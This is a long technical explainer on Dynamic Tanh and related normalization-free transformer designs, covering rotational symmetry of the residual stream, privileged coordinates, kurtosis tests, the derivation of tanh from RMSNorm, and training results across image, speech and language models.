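# Dynamic Tanh, nGPT and privileged coordinates in the transformer's residual stream

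## What would make a coordinate of the residual stream privileged?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of d numbers for each token from its first layer to its last. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back. In small models d is a few hundred, and in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands. A residual coordinate is one of the d numbers, say the 417th, in the order the computer stores them.

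A normalization layer usually rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before the next layer uses it. Two newer designs drop the normalization layer. Dynamic Tanh (DyT) replaces it with tanh, an S-shaped function, applied to each coordinate separately. The normalized transformer (nGPT) keeps its hidden states and weight vectors at length one and learns a separate step size for each coordinate. Both designs therefore handle the stream one coordinate at a time, which raises the question of whether a single coordinate comes to have statistics or a meaning that a random mixture of all the coordinates would lack.

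The answer matters most to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes from its internal numbers. If coordinates are special, they can study each one separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this makes little sense for the standard transformer, because the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that nothing in the architecture sets its coordinate axes apart from any other set of perpendicular directions.

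### The block and its two paths

A transformer layer consists of two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, then fetches a weighted sum of what those tokens hold. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each token alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, typically four times as long, applies a simple function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to come back to d numbers. If h is the stream vector of one token, both blocks update it in the same way:

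h ← h + F(Norm(h))

The h on the right is the skip path, which carries the stream past the block unchanged. The term F(Norm(h)) is the branch, which normalizes a copy of the stream, runs it through the block and adds the result to the stream. Modern transformers use this arrangement, called pre-norm, while early ones normalized the output of each block, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more, and an unembedding matrix turns the resulting vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

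In a pre-norm transformer, the blocks change the residual stream only by adding to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the blocks have added so far.

Two normalization layers are in common use. LayerNorm computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the d coordinates of this one token, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and γ (the gain) and β (the bias) are learned vectors with d entries each. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, leaves out the mean subtraction. Without a bias it reads

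RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / rms(x), with rms(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid division by zero. Apart from the gain, RMSNorm keeps the direction of x and sets its length to √d. LayerNorm first removes the component of x along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), then does the same.

### Why a rotation changes nothing

The blocks read from and write to the residual stream only through full matrices, which can mix all d coordinates. We can write a block as F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where W_in stands for the matrices that read from the stream (queries, keys and values in attention, the first matrix in the MLP), W_out for the matrix that writes to it, and σ for the computation between them.

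Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that QᵀQ = I, so multiplying a vector by Q preserves its length. The literature calls such matrices rotations, although some also reflect the space. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) acknowledges that this usage is loose, but it does no harm here. We now multiply the embedding by Q, so that every token starts at Qh instead of h. We also replace each W_in with W_in Qᵀ, each W_out with Q W_out, and the unembedding W_U with W_U Qᵀ.

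If we ignore normalization, the reading matrix produces W_in QᵀQx = W_in x, so σ receives its old input. The writing matrix then returns QF(x). Adding this to Qx from the skip path gives Q(x + F(x)), the old result rotated. The same holds at every later block, and the unembedding computes W_U QᵀQh = W_U h. The predictions are therefore unchanged, even though every coordinate of the stream now holds a mixture of all the old ones. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) give this derivation in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*. They also point out that W_in Qᵀ cancels Q before σ and Q W_out restores it afterwards, so Q does not have to pass through σ, which will matter for DyT.

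Normalization is different, since it acts on the stream directly, with no matrix in front of it. Here Q does have to pass through. For RMSNorm without its gain it does, and the proof takes one line. A rotation preserves length, so rms(Qx) = rms(x), and therefore

RMSNorm(Qx) = Qx / rms(x) = Q · RMSNorm(x)

For example, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, so RMSNorm turns it into (0.85, 1.13). Rotating that by 45 degrees gives (−0.2, 1.4). Rotating (3, 4) first gives (−0.71, 4.95), which still has a root mean square of 3.54, so RMSNorm again produces (−0.2, 1.4).

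The agreement fails when the layer has a gain. Suppose γ = (2, 1), so that the layer doubles the first coordinate. Rotating first and then normalizing with the gain gives (−0.4, 1.4), while normalizing with the gain first and then rotating gives (0.4, 2.0). The results differ because the gain acts along the coordinate axes, and a rotation moves the vector relative to them.

The remedy is to move the gain γ into the next weight matrix before rotating anything. A matrix multiplication always follows the normalization, and W_in(γ ⊙ n) equals (W_in diag(γ))n, where diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal. One can therefore replace W_in with W_in diag(γ) and set the gain to 1 without changing what the network computes. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, does this before rotating pre-norm networks.

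Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, stated the whole result as a theorem about transformers with RMSNorm and used it to compress trained models. They rotated the models so that the axes lined up with the directions of greatest variance in the stream, then deleted the coordinates with the least variance. On LLAMA-2 70B and OPT 66B they could remove up to 25% of the parameters and keep 99% of the accuracy on tasks without examples in the prompt; on the much smaller Phi-2 they kept 90%. So the symmetry holds in real networks despite rounding errors. SliceGPT can remove so much because some directions carry far more variance than others, even in a stream with no privileged basis. Those directions rotate with the stream, and nothing ties them to the coordinate axes.

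The skip path links all the blocks, so the symmetry requires the same rotation Q throughout the network. SliceGPT uses a different rotation for each block, but adds a matrix to every skip connection to do so. Every matrix that touches the stream must also be able to absorb its share of the rotation. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) gives a frozen unembedding as an example of a matrix that cannot.

The class of allowed transformations also depends on the normalization. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) describes the stream as free to change by any full-rank matrix, including those that stretch some directions and squeeze others. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a result of this type for an idealized class of networks. For any invertible matrix R, there is an equivalent network whose stream is R times the original, and a coordinate of the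 new stream is a multiple of an old one only if the matching row of R has a single non-zero entry. In a network that divides by the vector's length, stretching changes the divisor, so only rotations are generally safe, but they are enough to mix the coordinates.

### What mean subtraction changes

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This multiplies x by the matrix M = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector (1, 1, …, 1), and removes the component of x along 1. If a rotation Q changes the direction of 1, applying M after Q removes a different component of x, so LayerNorm(Qx) and Q · LayerNorm(x) generally differ, even without the gain and bias.

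This breaks the symmetry only partly. The all-ones direction makes the same angle with every coordinate axis, and in a stream of 1,280 coordinates the cosine of that angle is only 0.028. Rotations that fix the all-ones direction still commute with M, and they can mix the other 1,279 dimensions in any way. Mean subtraction therefore singles out one diagonal direction but treats all coordinates the same.

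Even LayerNorm's mean subtraction can be removed from a trained pre-norm transformer. Everything that reads the stream, including the unembedding, does so through a LayerNorm that discards the mean, so no part of the network uses the mean. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore multiply the embedding and every W_out by M. (Any bias that a block adds to its output must also be multiplied by M.) The mean μ of the stream's coordinates is then always 0, σ equals the root mean square, and LayerNorm becomes RMSNorm. The gain goes into the next matrix as before, and the bias β adds a constant, W_in β, to the next block's bias. After these steps, any rotation can be applied to the stream, with the weights adjusted to match, without changing the network's output.

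The points above concern what a finished network computes, but two networks that compute the same function can still respond differently to the next training step. A gain that the optimizer adjusts coordinate by coordinate stays tied to the axes throughout training. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* lists these gains among the things that can tie a stream to its coordinates. In their 2023 experiments, Elhage and colleagues removed this tie by using an RMSNorm with a single learned scale for all coordinates, which makes the operation identical in every orthonormal basis.

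### The contrast with MLP neurons

Inside the MLP block, by contrast, the choice of coordinates matters. After multiplying by W_in, the block applies a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, to each entry separately. Researchers call these entries neurons. No matrix comes between the rotated vector and the function to undo the rotation, so rotating before ReLU can give a different result from rotating after it. For example, ReLU takes (1, −1) to (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating (1, −1) first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The only orthogonal matrices that give the same result before or after ReLU are those that just reorder the neurons.

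Ferrando and colleagues reach the usual conclusion that an elementwise function makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own, and therefore better objects for interpretation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* accordingly lists MLP activations, tokens and attention patterns as having a privileged basis, but not the residual stream or the queries, keys and values of attention. DyT applies its elementwise function to the stream itself, at the input to each block, so one might expect stream coordinates to become rather like neurons. How far they do depends on what "privileged" means.

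### One word for three claims

The literature uses "privileged" for three different claims. A coordinate is privileged by architecture if the network's operations single out the coordinate axes, so that changing the weights cannot in general compensate for a rotation of the stream. One can determine this from the design before training. A coordinate is privileged statistically if a trained model's activations look different along the axes than along random directions, for instance because a few coordinates hold very large values. It is privileged in meaning if features, the properties of the input that the network represents, lie along the axes. Ideally, one could then read a feature such as the language of a text off a single coordinate.

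Authors switch between these meanings. The 2021 definition already combines two of them, since it refers to an architecture that encourages features to align with the axes. Elhage and colleagues (2023) infer a privileged basis from the statistics of activations. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes privileged coordinates as ones whose statistics differ from the rest, but also calls the direction of the model's own prediction privileged. That direction is defined by content and need not be near any axis.

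None of the claims implies another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that an elementwise function gives features an incentive to align with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will, so the claim about architecture doesn't imply the claim about meaning. Many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated things. The paper favours superposition as the explanation: a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, most of which cannot be axes. The claim about architecture doesn't imply the claim about statistics either. A network with an elementwise function on its stream could still spread every feature evenly over all coordinates, and its activations would then look the same along the axes as in any other direction.

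A coordinate can also have unusual statistics when nothing in the architecture singles it out. The 2023 experiments found extreme coordinates in a model whose design treats all bases alike, and the suspected cause is the optimizer. Such coordinates may carry very little information. If one stays near 20 for every token of every text while the others stay near zero, it is easy to notice, but an observer can't use it to work out which token is present.

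Coordinates can also be meaningful without standing out statistically. If every coordinate held exactly one feature, many features were active at once, and their strengths followed a bell curve, each coordinate would be meaningful but the vector would look like noise. Nor does meaning require a special architecture. In any network with full rotational symmetry, some Q carries any chosen set of up to d features with perpendicular directions onto the axes. The rebuilt network computes the same function, with one of the chosen features on each of those coordinates. A different Q destroys this alignment. Privilege in statistics or in meaning therefore depends on a network's weights, while all networks with the same design share any privilege that comes from architecture.

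### Kurtosis as a test

A statistical test for privilege compares the stream with what we would expect if its axes were arbitrary. In that case, a feature should point in a random direction relative to the axes and put about 1/√d of its length on each coordinate, where d is the number of coordinates. The model in the 2023 experiments had 1,280 coordinates, which gives 1/√1280 ≈ 0.028. If the axes were arbitrary, it would be very surprising for one coordinate to hold a large part of the whole vector.

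Elhage and colleagues turned this into a single number, the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Treat the d coordinates of one token as d samples, subtract their mean, and compute

kurtosis = (average of the fourth powers) / (average of the squares)²

Kurtosis uses fourth powers, so large entries affect it strongly. A Gaussian distribution (bell curve) has a kurtosis of 3 whatever its width. A vector of 1,280 coordinates has a kurtosis of about 1,280 if only one is non-zero, and about 128 if ten are non-zero and equal. Overwriting one coordinate of a Gaussian vector of the same length, with a standard deviation of 1, raises the kurtosis to only about 3.8 if the new value is 6, but to about 74 if it is 20.

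The Gaussian is the right baseline because a random direction in d dimensions can be drawn by taking d independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling them to a vector of length one. The stream is a sum of features, each with its own strength, and a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian. If all the features point in random directions, a token's coordinates should therefore have a kurtosis close to 3. For a single token with 1,280 coordinates, chance alone shifts the kurtosis by about 0.14 either way, which is one reason to average over many tokens.

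An average kurtosis clearly above 3 shows that the axes are statistically special, since a random choice of basis would almost never produce it. But an average of 3 does not show that they are ordinary. The stream with one Gaussian feature per coordinate would also average 3, even though each coordinate carries meaning. Elhage and colleagues concede this but think it unlikely in practice, because they expect features to be sparse, meaning absent from most tokens. Even so, an average of 3 in a DyT network would leave open whether its coordinates carry meaning, and a high average would not show whether the tanh had caused it. Some papers report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so a Gaussian scores 0.

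Two patterns can raise the figure. An outlier dimension is a residual coordinate with unusually large values across many tokens. In the 2023 work, "large" meant an absolute value above 6, a threshold that suited the models studied but has no special significance for others. A massive activation is an extremely large value at a few coordinates of a few particular tokens, often the first token of the text.

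Averaging kurtosis over tokens can blur the difference between a massive activation and an outlier dimension. If one token in a thousand has a kurtosis of 1,280 and the others have 3, the average is 4.3, which a mild outlier dimension present in every token could also produce. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) therefore reports two more quantities for the most prominent coordinate. Persistence is the fraction of layers in which that coordinate is the largest outlier. Start-token concentration is its magnitude on the first token divided by its magnitude over all tokens, and a ratio well above one points to a massive activation.

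## What does Dynamic Tanh compute, and why can it stand in for layer normalization?

Dynamic Tanh began with a plot of what LayerNorm does to individual numbers. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, March 2025) examined three trained transformers: ViT-B for image classification, wav2vec 2.0 Large for speech, and DiT-XL for image generation. The researchers ran a small batch of examples through each model and recorded every number that entered and left the LayerNorm layers. They then plotted output against input for four layers per model, using the output before the gain and bias were applied.

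In the early layers the points lay close to a straight line. In most of the deeper layers they formed an S-shaped curve, nearly straight around zero and flattening on both sides. About 99% of the points fell in the straight part. The rest were extreme inputs, above 50 or below −50 in the ViT, and the layer brought them much closer to the others. The curve resembles the graph of tanh, which passes through zero with a slope of 1 and levels off at 1 and −1.

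### How straight lines make an S

LayerNorm is linear for each token, so the S shape looks odd at first. Within one token, μ and σ are fixed, so all the coordinates lie on a straight line with slope 1/σ. Zhu and colleagues saw these lines when they coloured the points by token. The slopes differ because each token has its own σ.

Suppose a token has 768 coordinates, the width of ViT-B, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its line has a slope of 1, and nearly all its inputs lie between −3 and 3. If a similar token has one coordinate of 60, σ rises to about 2.4, so its line is flatter and LayerNorm maps 60 to about 25. If that coordinate is 200 instead, σ rises to 7.3 and the output is 27.4, so more than tripling the input raises the output by less than a tenth. The plot forms an S because steep lines fill its middle and only flat lines reach its edges.

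LayerNorm has to flatten extreme values somewhat, because with d coordinates none of its outputs (before gain and bias) can exceed √(d − 1), which is 27.7 in this example. For RMSNorm, the usual choice in language models, the limit is √d. The plots show that trained networks do have extreme values, but many other S-shaped functions would fit the plots roughly as well as tanh. The plots also come from only three models, none of which is a language model.

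Zhu and colleagues also coloured the points by coordinate (they say "channel") for two of the ViT layers. The coordinates covered very different ranges, and only a few reached extreme values. Those extreme values form the flat ends of the S, so LayerNorm squashes them the most. These few coordinates already stood out in a ViT with ordinary LayerNorm, so a tanh can't be the reason for their size. We can't work out from the plot how many such coordinates there are, because Zhu and colleagues showed only a sample and made sure it included extreme ones.

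### The formula and where the layer sits

DyT replaces the whole fan of lines with one fixed curve:

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

Here α is a single learned number per layer, while γ and β are the same gain and bias as in LayerNorm. A small α keeps the inputs in the nearly straight middle of the tanh curve, and a large α pushes them into saturation, where tanh(αx) is close to 1 or −1 and hardly changes with x. The gain and bias then limit each output coordinate to values between βᵢ − |γᵢ| and βᵢ + |γᵢ|.

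Training starts with every γᵢ at 1 and every βᵢ at 0. The starting value of α is 0.5, except in language models, where α needs more careful tuning. At these values, an input of 0.2 becomes 0.0997, just under half, while an input of 10 becomes 0.9999. Zhu and colleagues point out that DyT is not a normalization layer, because it computes no mean, standard deviation or other statistic. Each output coordinate depends on one input coordinate and on learned parameters.

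One DyT layer takes the place of one normalization layer. In a pre-norm transformer, that means one before each attention block, one before each MLP block and one before the final output projection (the unembedding, in a language model). The functions inside the MLP stay as they were. The update of the stream becomes

h ← h + F(DyT(h))

The tanh acts only on the copy of the stream that enters the branch. The skip path stays linear, so the stream is still a running sum. A coordinate of 300 remains 300 in the stream, even if the block receives only the saturated value. The design does not limit the stream's coordinates, although *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports lower peak values when a LLaMA model of about one billion parameters uses DyT. The last DyT layer transforms the stream itself, but no block comes after it.

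Some models needed small adjustments. In LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the embeddings by an extra learned number that starts at √d. Without it, the activations started so small that training made little progress. This number is the same for all coordinates, so it doesn't favour any of them. In DiT, the gain and bias of LayerNorm also carry the class of image that the model should generate, so Zhu and colleagues kept them and replaced only the normalization with tanh(αx).

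### Speech models: a probable exception

In the two speech models, the tanh probably acted on the stream itself at every block. Zhu and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 Base and Large on LibriSpeech, which contains 960 hours of speech, using the official code and its original settings. PyTorch's *Source code for torchaudio.pipelines._wav2vec2.impl* lists the original models' settings, with encoder_layer_norm_first set to False for both models trained on LibriSpeech. According to PyTorch's *torchaudio.models.wav2vec2_model*, this puts one LayerNorm between attention and the MLP and another after the MLP. This is the older post-norm order, in which each LayerNorm normalizes the sum of the skip path and the branch.

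If Zhu and colleagues replaced these layers where they stood, the update was

h ← DyT(h + F(h))

"Transformers without Normalization" doesn't report whether its two speech models use pre-norm or post-norm order, so post-norm is an inference from the original models. The group normalization layer kept near the input of both models supports this inference. PyTorch's settings include that layer for the two LibriSpeech models, but not for the version of Large trained on the much bigger Libri-Light collection, which uses pre-norm order.

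With this order there is no linear skip path from the first layer to the last. The whole stream passes through a tanh twice per layer, or 24 times in Base (12 layers) and 48 times in Large (24 layers). After each tanh, coordinate i lies within |γᵢ| of βᵢ, and the stream is no longer a running sum of the blocks' outputs. Both models still reached about the same loss as with LayerNorm. They are a more direct example of applying an elementwise function to the stream than LLaMA or ViT, where the tanh is applied on the branch.

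### What value α takes

Zhu and colleagues found that α follows the inverse of the standard deviation (1/std) of the layer's inputs. They recorded both after every epoch (one pass through the training data) for two DyT layers of a ViT-B, and the two values fell and then rose together. In two trained networks, ViT-B and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B, layers with a larger 1/std generally had a larger α. Deeper layers tended to have inputs with a larger standard deviation, and a smaller α.

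Multiplying by α resembles LayerNorm's division by σ, but LayerNorm computes a separate σ for each token, whereas α reflects the spread of all tokens and coordinates together. Suppose half the tokens have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 3, all with a mean of 0. The pooled standard deviation is 2.24, so α would be about 1/2.24, or 0.45. Before gain and bias, LayerNorm turns an input of 2 into 2 in the first group and 0.67 in the second, while DyT turns it into 0.71 in both. Because α is fixed after training, DyT can't adjust to an unusual text or image as LayerNorm does.

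α multiplies every value by the same factor, so only the tanh can shrink extreme values proportionally more than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a standard image classification test, training diverged when Zhu and colleagues removed the tanh and kept α. Removing α lowered ViT-B's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

If α is close to 1/std, rather than merely correlated with it, many ordinary inputs reach the curved part of the tanh. An input one standard deviation from zero becomes tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, about a quarter less than the 1 a linear function would give. The finding that 99% of points fall in the linear part comes from networks with LayerNorm, so it may not hold for networks trained with DyT.

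### From RMSNorm to tanh

Zhu and colleagues chose tanh because of the plots. Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, derived it from RMSNorm instead. RMSNorm is the natural starting point because DyT doesn't subtract a mean. If we leave out the gain and write ‖x‖ for the length of the vector x, RMSNorm is

yᵢ = √d · xᵢ / ‖x‖

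The first step is to work out how each output changes with each input:

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = (√d / ‖x‖) · (δᵢⱼ − yᵢyⱼ/d)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. These derivatives form a d × d matrix, the Jacobian. Its diagonal entries describe how a coordinate responds to its own input. The off-diagonal entries describe how it responds to the others, which happens because all coordinates share the divisor ‖x‖.

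The second step removes every trace of the other coordinates. Stollenwerk sets the off-diagonal entries to zero and replaces ‖x‖ with a constant, which we can call N. This leaves one equation per coordinate:

dyᵢ/dxᵢ = (√d / N) · (1 − yᵢ²/d)

The third step is to solve it. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², so the solution that passes through zero is

yᵢ = √d · tanh(xᵢ/N)

This is DyT with α = 1/N, every γᵢ equal to √d and no bias. Stollenwerk replaces ‖x‖ with 1/√α, which would give tanh(√α·x), but his result, tanh(αx), requires 1/α. The version that Stollenwerk (2026) published at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, has the same mismatch. *SeeDNorm* (2025) repeats the derivation for a constant root mean square c and obtains √d · tanh(x/(c√d)), which agrees with the formula above because c√d is the length of the vector.

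Each off-diagonal entry is small. For ordinary coordinates, whose outputs are near 1 in size, yᵢyⱼ/d is about 1/d. But each row has d − 1 of these entries, and their combined effect is large. If every coordinate of a token grows by 1%, the output of RMSNorm doesn't change, because the off-diagonal terms cancel the diagonal one. Without them, an ordinary output would grow by nearly 1%.

The derivation also gives a much smaller α than training does. It sets α to 1/‖x‖, or 1/(√d · rms), which for the 768 coordinates of ViT-B is about 28 times smaller than 1/rms. An α that small would keep ordinary inputs well within the nearly straight part of the tanh curve. Zhu and colleagues describe α as approximating 1/std. If that holds for α's magnitude, a trained DyT layer does not closely match the RMSNorm it replaces, and the surrounding weights must have adapted to a more strongly curved function.

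### The inverse-square-root alternative

Stollenwerk then found an elementwise function that needs no derivatives. We can split the squared length of x into xᵢ² and the sum of the squares of all the other coordinates, rᵢ². RMSNorm becomes

yᵢ = √d · xᵢ / √(rᵢ² + xᵢ²)

Replacing rᵢ² with a learned constant b gives

yᵢ = √d · xᵢ / √(b + xᵢ²)

Stollenwerk calls this function the Dynamic Inverse Square Root Unit, or DyISRU. (He writes β for b, but β is the bias here.) In his account, DyT is an approximation because it omits the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian, while DyISRU is the exact elementwise counterpart of RMSNorm.

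Tanh and DyISRU differ because their derivations hold different quantities constant. The derivation of tanh fixes the whole length ‖x‖, including the part that comes from xᵢ, whereas that of DyISRU fixes only the part that comes from the other coordinates. If we drop the off-diagonal terms in the second step above but let ‖x‖ grow with xᵢ, the solution of the equation is DyISRU. The off-diagonal entries can't explain the difference, because both functions are elementwise and so have zeros there.

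This makes almost no difference for an ordinary coordinate, because xᵢ² is a tiny share of the squared length, but for an outlier xᵢ² can be most of the squared length. For example, a token with 100 coordinates, all equal to 2 or −2, has a length of 20 and a root mean square of 2. If one coordinate is raised to 40, it contributes about 80% of the new squared length. The table compares the size of the outputs, with α = 1/20 for DyT and b = 396 for DyISRU.

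| Function | Ordinary coordinate, no outlier | Ordinary coordinate, with outlier | The outlier (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 1.00 | 0.45 | 8.95 |
| DyT, 10 · tanh(x/20) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.64 |
| DyISRU, 10x/√(396 + x²) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.95 |

DyISRU gives the outlier the same value as RMSNorm does, and DyT gives it a higher one. Doubling the outlier to 80 raises its value to 9.70 under RMSNorm and DyISRU and to 9.99 under DyT, almost at the limit of 10. As the input grows, the gap to the limit shrinks exponentially for tanh but only as the inverse square of the input for DyISRU. DyISRU therefore preserves more of the difference between a large value and a very large one.

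Stollenwerk tested this in a simulation. He drew 100 numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, raised the largest in nine steps of 5 and applied RMSNorm each time. Then he fitted both functions to the normalized outliers. DyT's average error was 0.33, and DyISRU's was less than 0.01. With other distributions and standard deviations, DyT's error was 0.20 to 0.33, and DyISRU's was at most 0.01.

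But the simulation favours DyISRU because only the outlier changes, so the sum of squares of the other 99 coordinates stays constant, as DyISRU assumes. In a real network this sum varies from token to token, which is why the lines in the plots have different slopes. Under RMSNorm, when a token has two outliers, each also increases the divisor applied to the other, and no elementwise function can reproduce that.

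### Does a closer match train better?

Stollenwerk ran no training experiments, but Chen, Lu and colleagues trained networks with both functions in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026). They were searching for a better replacement, which they named Derf. Their version of the inverse-square-root function is x/√(x² + 1), applied to αx. It equals DyISRU up to a constant factor, which γ can absorb. ViT-B reached 82.2% accuracy on ImageNet with this function and 82.5% with tanh.

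Both figures rose by 0.1 points when Chen and colleagues added a learned shift to the input. With the shift, tanh also did slightly better in two DiT image generators. Tanh was ahead in every comparison, though only by a small margin, so there is no sign that imitating RMSNorm more closely on outliers helps training.

Chen and colleagues also changed the shape of the curve in ViT-B to see which parts matter. Training failed with a straight line, as Zhu and colleagues also found. The function doesn't need an upper limit, since ViT-B reached 82.2% accuracy with arcsinh, which grows without bound but only about as fast as a logarithm. The fastest-growing function that still worked was sign(x) · ln(x² + 1), whereas x^(2/3) grew too fast and training diverged. Clipping the unbounded functions at a fixed value usually improved accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

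The curve also has to respond to inputs near zero, where most of them lie. When Chen and colleagues made tanh flat between −2 and 2, accuracy fell to 81.1%, and training failed when the flat stretch ran from −3 to 3. Training also failed when they moved the curve by 2 units in any direction. Functions that rise and then fall trained, but reached only 80.7% to 81.6%. So at least in ViT-B, a replacement for LayerNorm has to compress large values strongly, stay sensitive to small ones and keep its outputs roughly centred on zero, but it doesn't have to be tanh.

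### What the layer gives up

In the example with 100 coordinates, the outlier cut the other outputs of RMSNorm from 1.00 to 0.45, while DyT and DyISRU left them at 1.00. A network with RMSNorm can therefore use one very large coordinate to shrink all the other coordinates that a block receives from that token. Within a DyT layer, a coordinate can't affect the others, so a network would need attention or the MLP to do the same.

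DyT's output also depends on the overall size of the token's vector. If we double all 100 coordinates of the token without an outlier, RMSNorm still returns values of size 1.00, but DyT returns values of size 1.97. A block after DyT therefore receives larger inputs when the vector is longer, until the tanh saturates.

Dynamic Tanh also changes the vector's direction, which RMSNorm without its gain preserves. For example, tanh with α = 1 maps (3, 4) to (0.995, 0.999), which lies almost exactly on the diagonal. How much the direction changes depends on where the vector lies relative to the coordinate axes, which casts doubt on the rotational symmetry of the residual stream.

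DyT acts on each coordinate separately, so its Jacobian is diagonal, with entries γᵢ · α · (1 − tanh²(αxᵢ)), whereas LayerNorm's Jacobian is a full d × d matrix. This is an advantage for interpretability. *SCALAR* (2025), a study of how features in small language models interact, used DyT because its diagonal Jacobian made the Jacobian of the MLP block practical to compute.

The missing statistic may also make deep networks harder to train. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) analyses how much gradients, which the optimizer uses to update the weights, grow as they pass backward through an untrained network. They grow as a power of the depth with pre-norm LayerNorm, but with DyT and similar functions they grow as a stretched exponential, which eventually overtakes any power. The analysis suggests that training with DyT is more sensitive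 to the initial weights and other settings.

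## How well do transformers with Dynamic Tanh train?

Zhu and colleagues trained each model twice, once with its usual normalization and once with DyT, and mostly kept the published training settings. Those settings came from models with normalization, so if anything they favour the normalized versions. The paper reports one number per model, with no measure of spread across repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

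### Images, speech and DNA

On ImageNet, DyT raised the accuracy of ViT-B from 82.3% to 82.5% and that of ViT-L from 83.1% to 83.6%. The validation set has 50,000 images, so ViT-B classified 100 more of them correctly. ConvNeXt-B stayed at 83.7% and ConvNeXt-L rose by 0.1 points. The accuracy of four ViTs pretrained on unlabelled images changed by between −0.1 and +0.4 points.

DyT had mixed results on the DiT image generators, which were scored by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a comparison of the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and DyT improved FID from 64.9 to 63.9 for DiT-B and from 45.9 to 45.7 for DiT-L, but worsened it from 19.9 to 20.8 for DiT-XL, the largest and best model. Zhu and colleagues tuned the learning rate on the LayerNorm models and reused it for DyT, but they did not initialize the two versions identically. DiT normally starts certain weights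 at zero, and they dropped this practice for the DyT models only, because it hurt those models' performance.

With DyT, the loss of the two wav2vec 2.0 speech models changed by at most 0.01, and two models of DNA sequences kept the same accuracy. DyT failed as a replacement for batch normalization, an older method that computes its statistics across many examples. The swap reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from 76.2% to 68.9%.

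Before DyT, researchers had trained transformers without normalization either by choosing the starting weights carefully (Fixup and SkipInit) or by controlling the size of the weight matrices (σReparam). After a learning-rate search for every method, ViT-B reached 82.8% with DyT, 82.5% with σReparam, 77.2% with Fixup and 74.1% with SkipInit.

The DyT version of ViT-B reached 61.0% accuracy without tanh before training diverged, and 81.1% without α. Replacing tanh with a hard clip at −1 and 1 gave 82.2%, almost as good as tanh, while a sigmoid, whose outputs are all positive, gave 81.6%.

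### Language models and the starting value of α

In the largest test, Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. Training loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. With RMSNorm, the four models ended with losses of 1.59, 1.53, 1.50 and 1.45. With DyT, the loss was 0.01 higher for the two smaller models and the same for the two larger ones. An increase of 0.01 means the correct token received about 1% less probability. At every size, the average score on 15 tasks without examples in the prompt was the same to three decimals with DyT as with RMSNorm.

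Zhu and colleagues tuned the starting value of α for each of these models by training the model on 30 billion tokens with different values. The best value was higher for the DyT layers before attention than for the rest. At 7B, it was 0.8 for the layers before attention and 0.2 for the others. The corresponding values were 0.6 and 0.15 at 13B, and 0.2 and 0.05 at both 34B and 70B.

The model's width, meaning its number of residual coordinates, accounts for this trend. With 1,024 coordinates, the best starting value of α was 1.0 everywhere. With 2,048, it was 1.0 before attention and 0.5 elsewhere, and with 8,192, it was 0.2 before attention and 0.05 elsewhere. Changing the depth from 8 to 64 layers made no difference. Zhu and colleagues suspect that language models are sensitive to α because they are so much wider than the other models, but they don't explain the mechanism.

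Outside language models, starting values of α between 0.5 and 1.2 generally worked. The main exception was ViT-L, whose training diverged above 0.6 unless the learning rate was lowered. Larger models and higher learning rates needed a smaller starting α. At the default of 0.5, DyT was about as stable as LayerNorm, which also fails in large ViTs when the learning rate is too high.

*SeeDNorm* points out that, unlike RMSNorm, DyT doesn't adjust gradients for the length of a token's vector. Under RMSNorm, doubling that length halves the gradient passed back, which damps the effect of growing activations. In the straight part of the tanh curve, DyT's gradient depends on α and the gain but not on the vector's length, and in the flat part it nearly vanishes.

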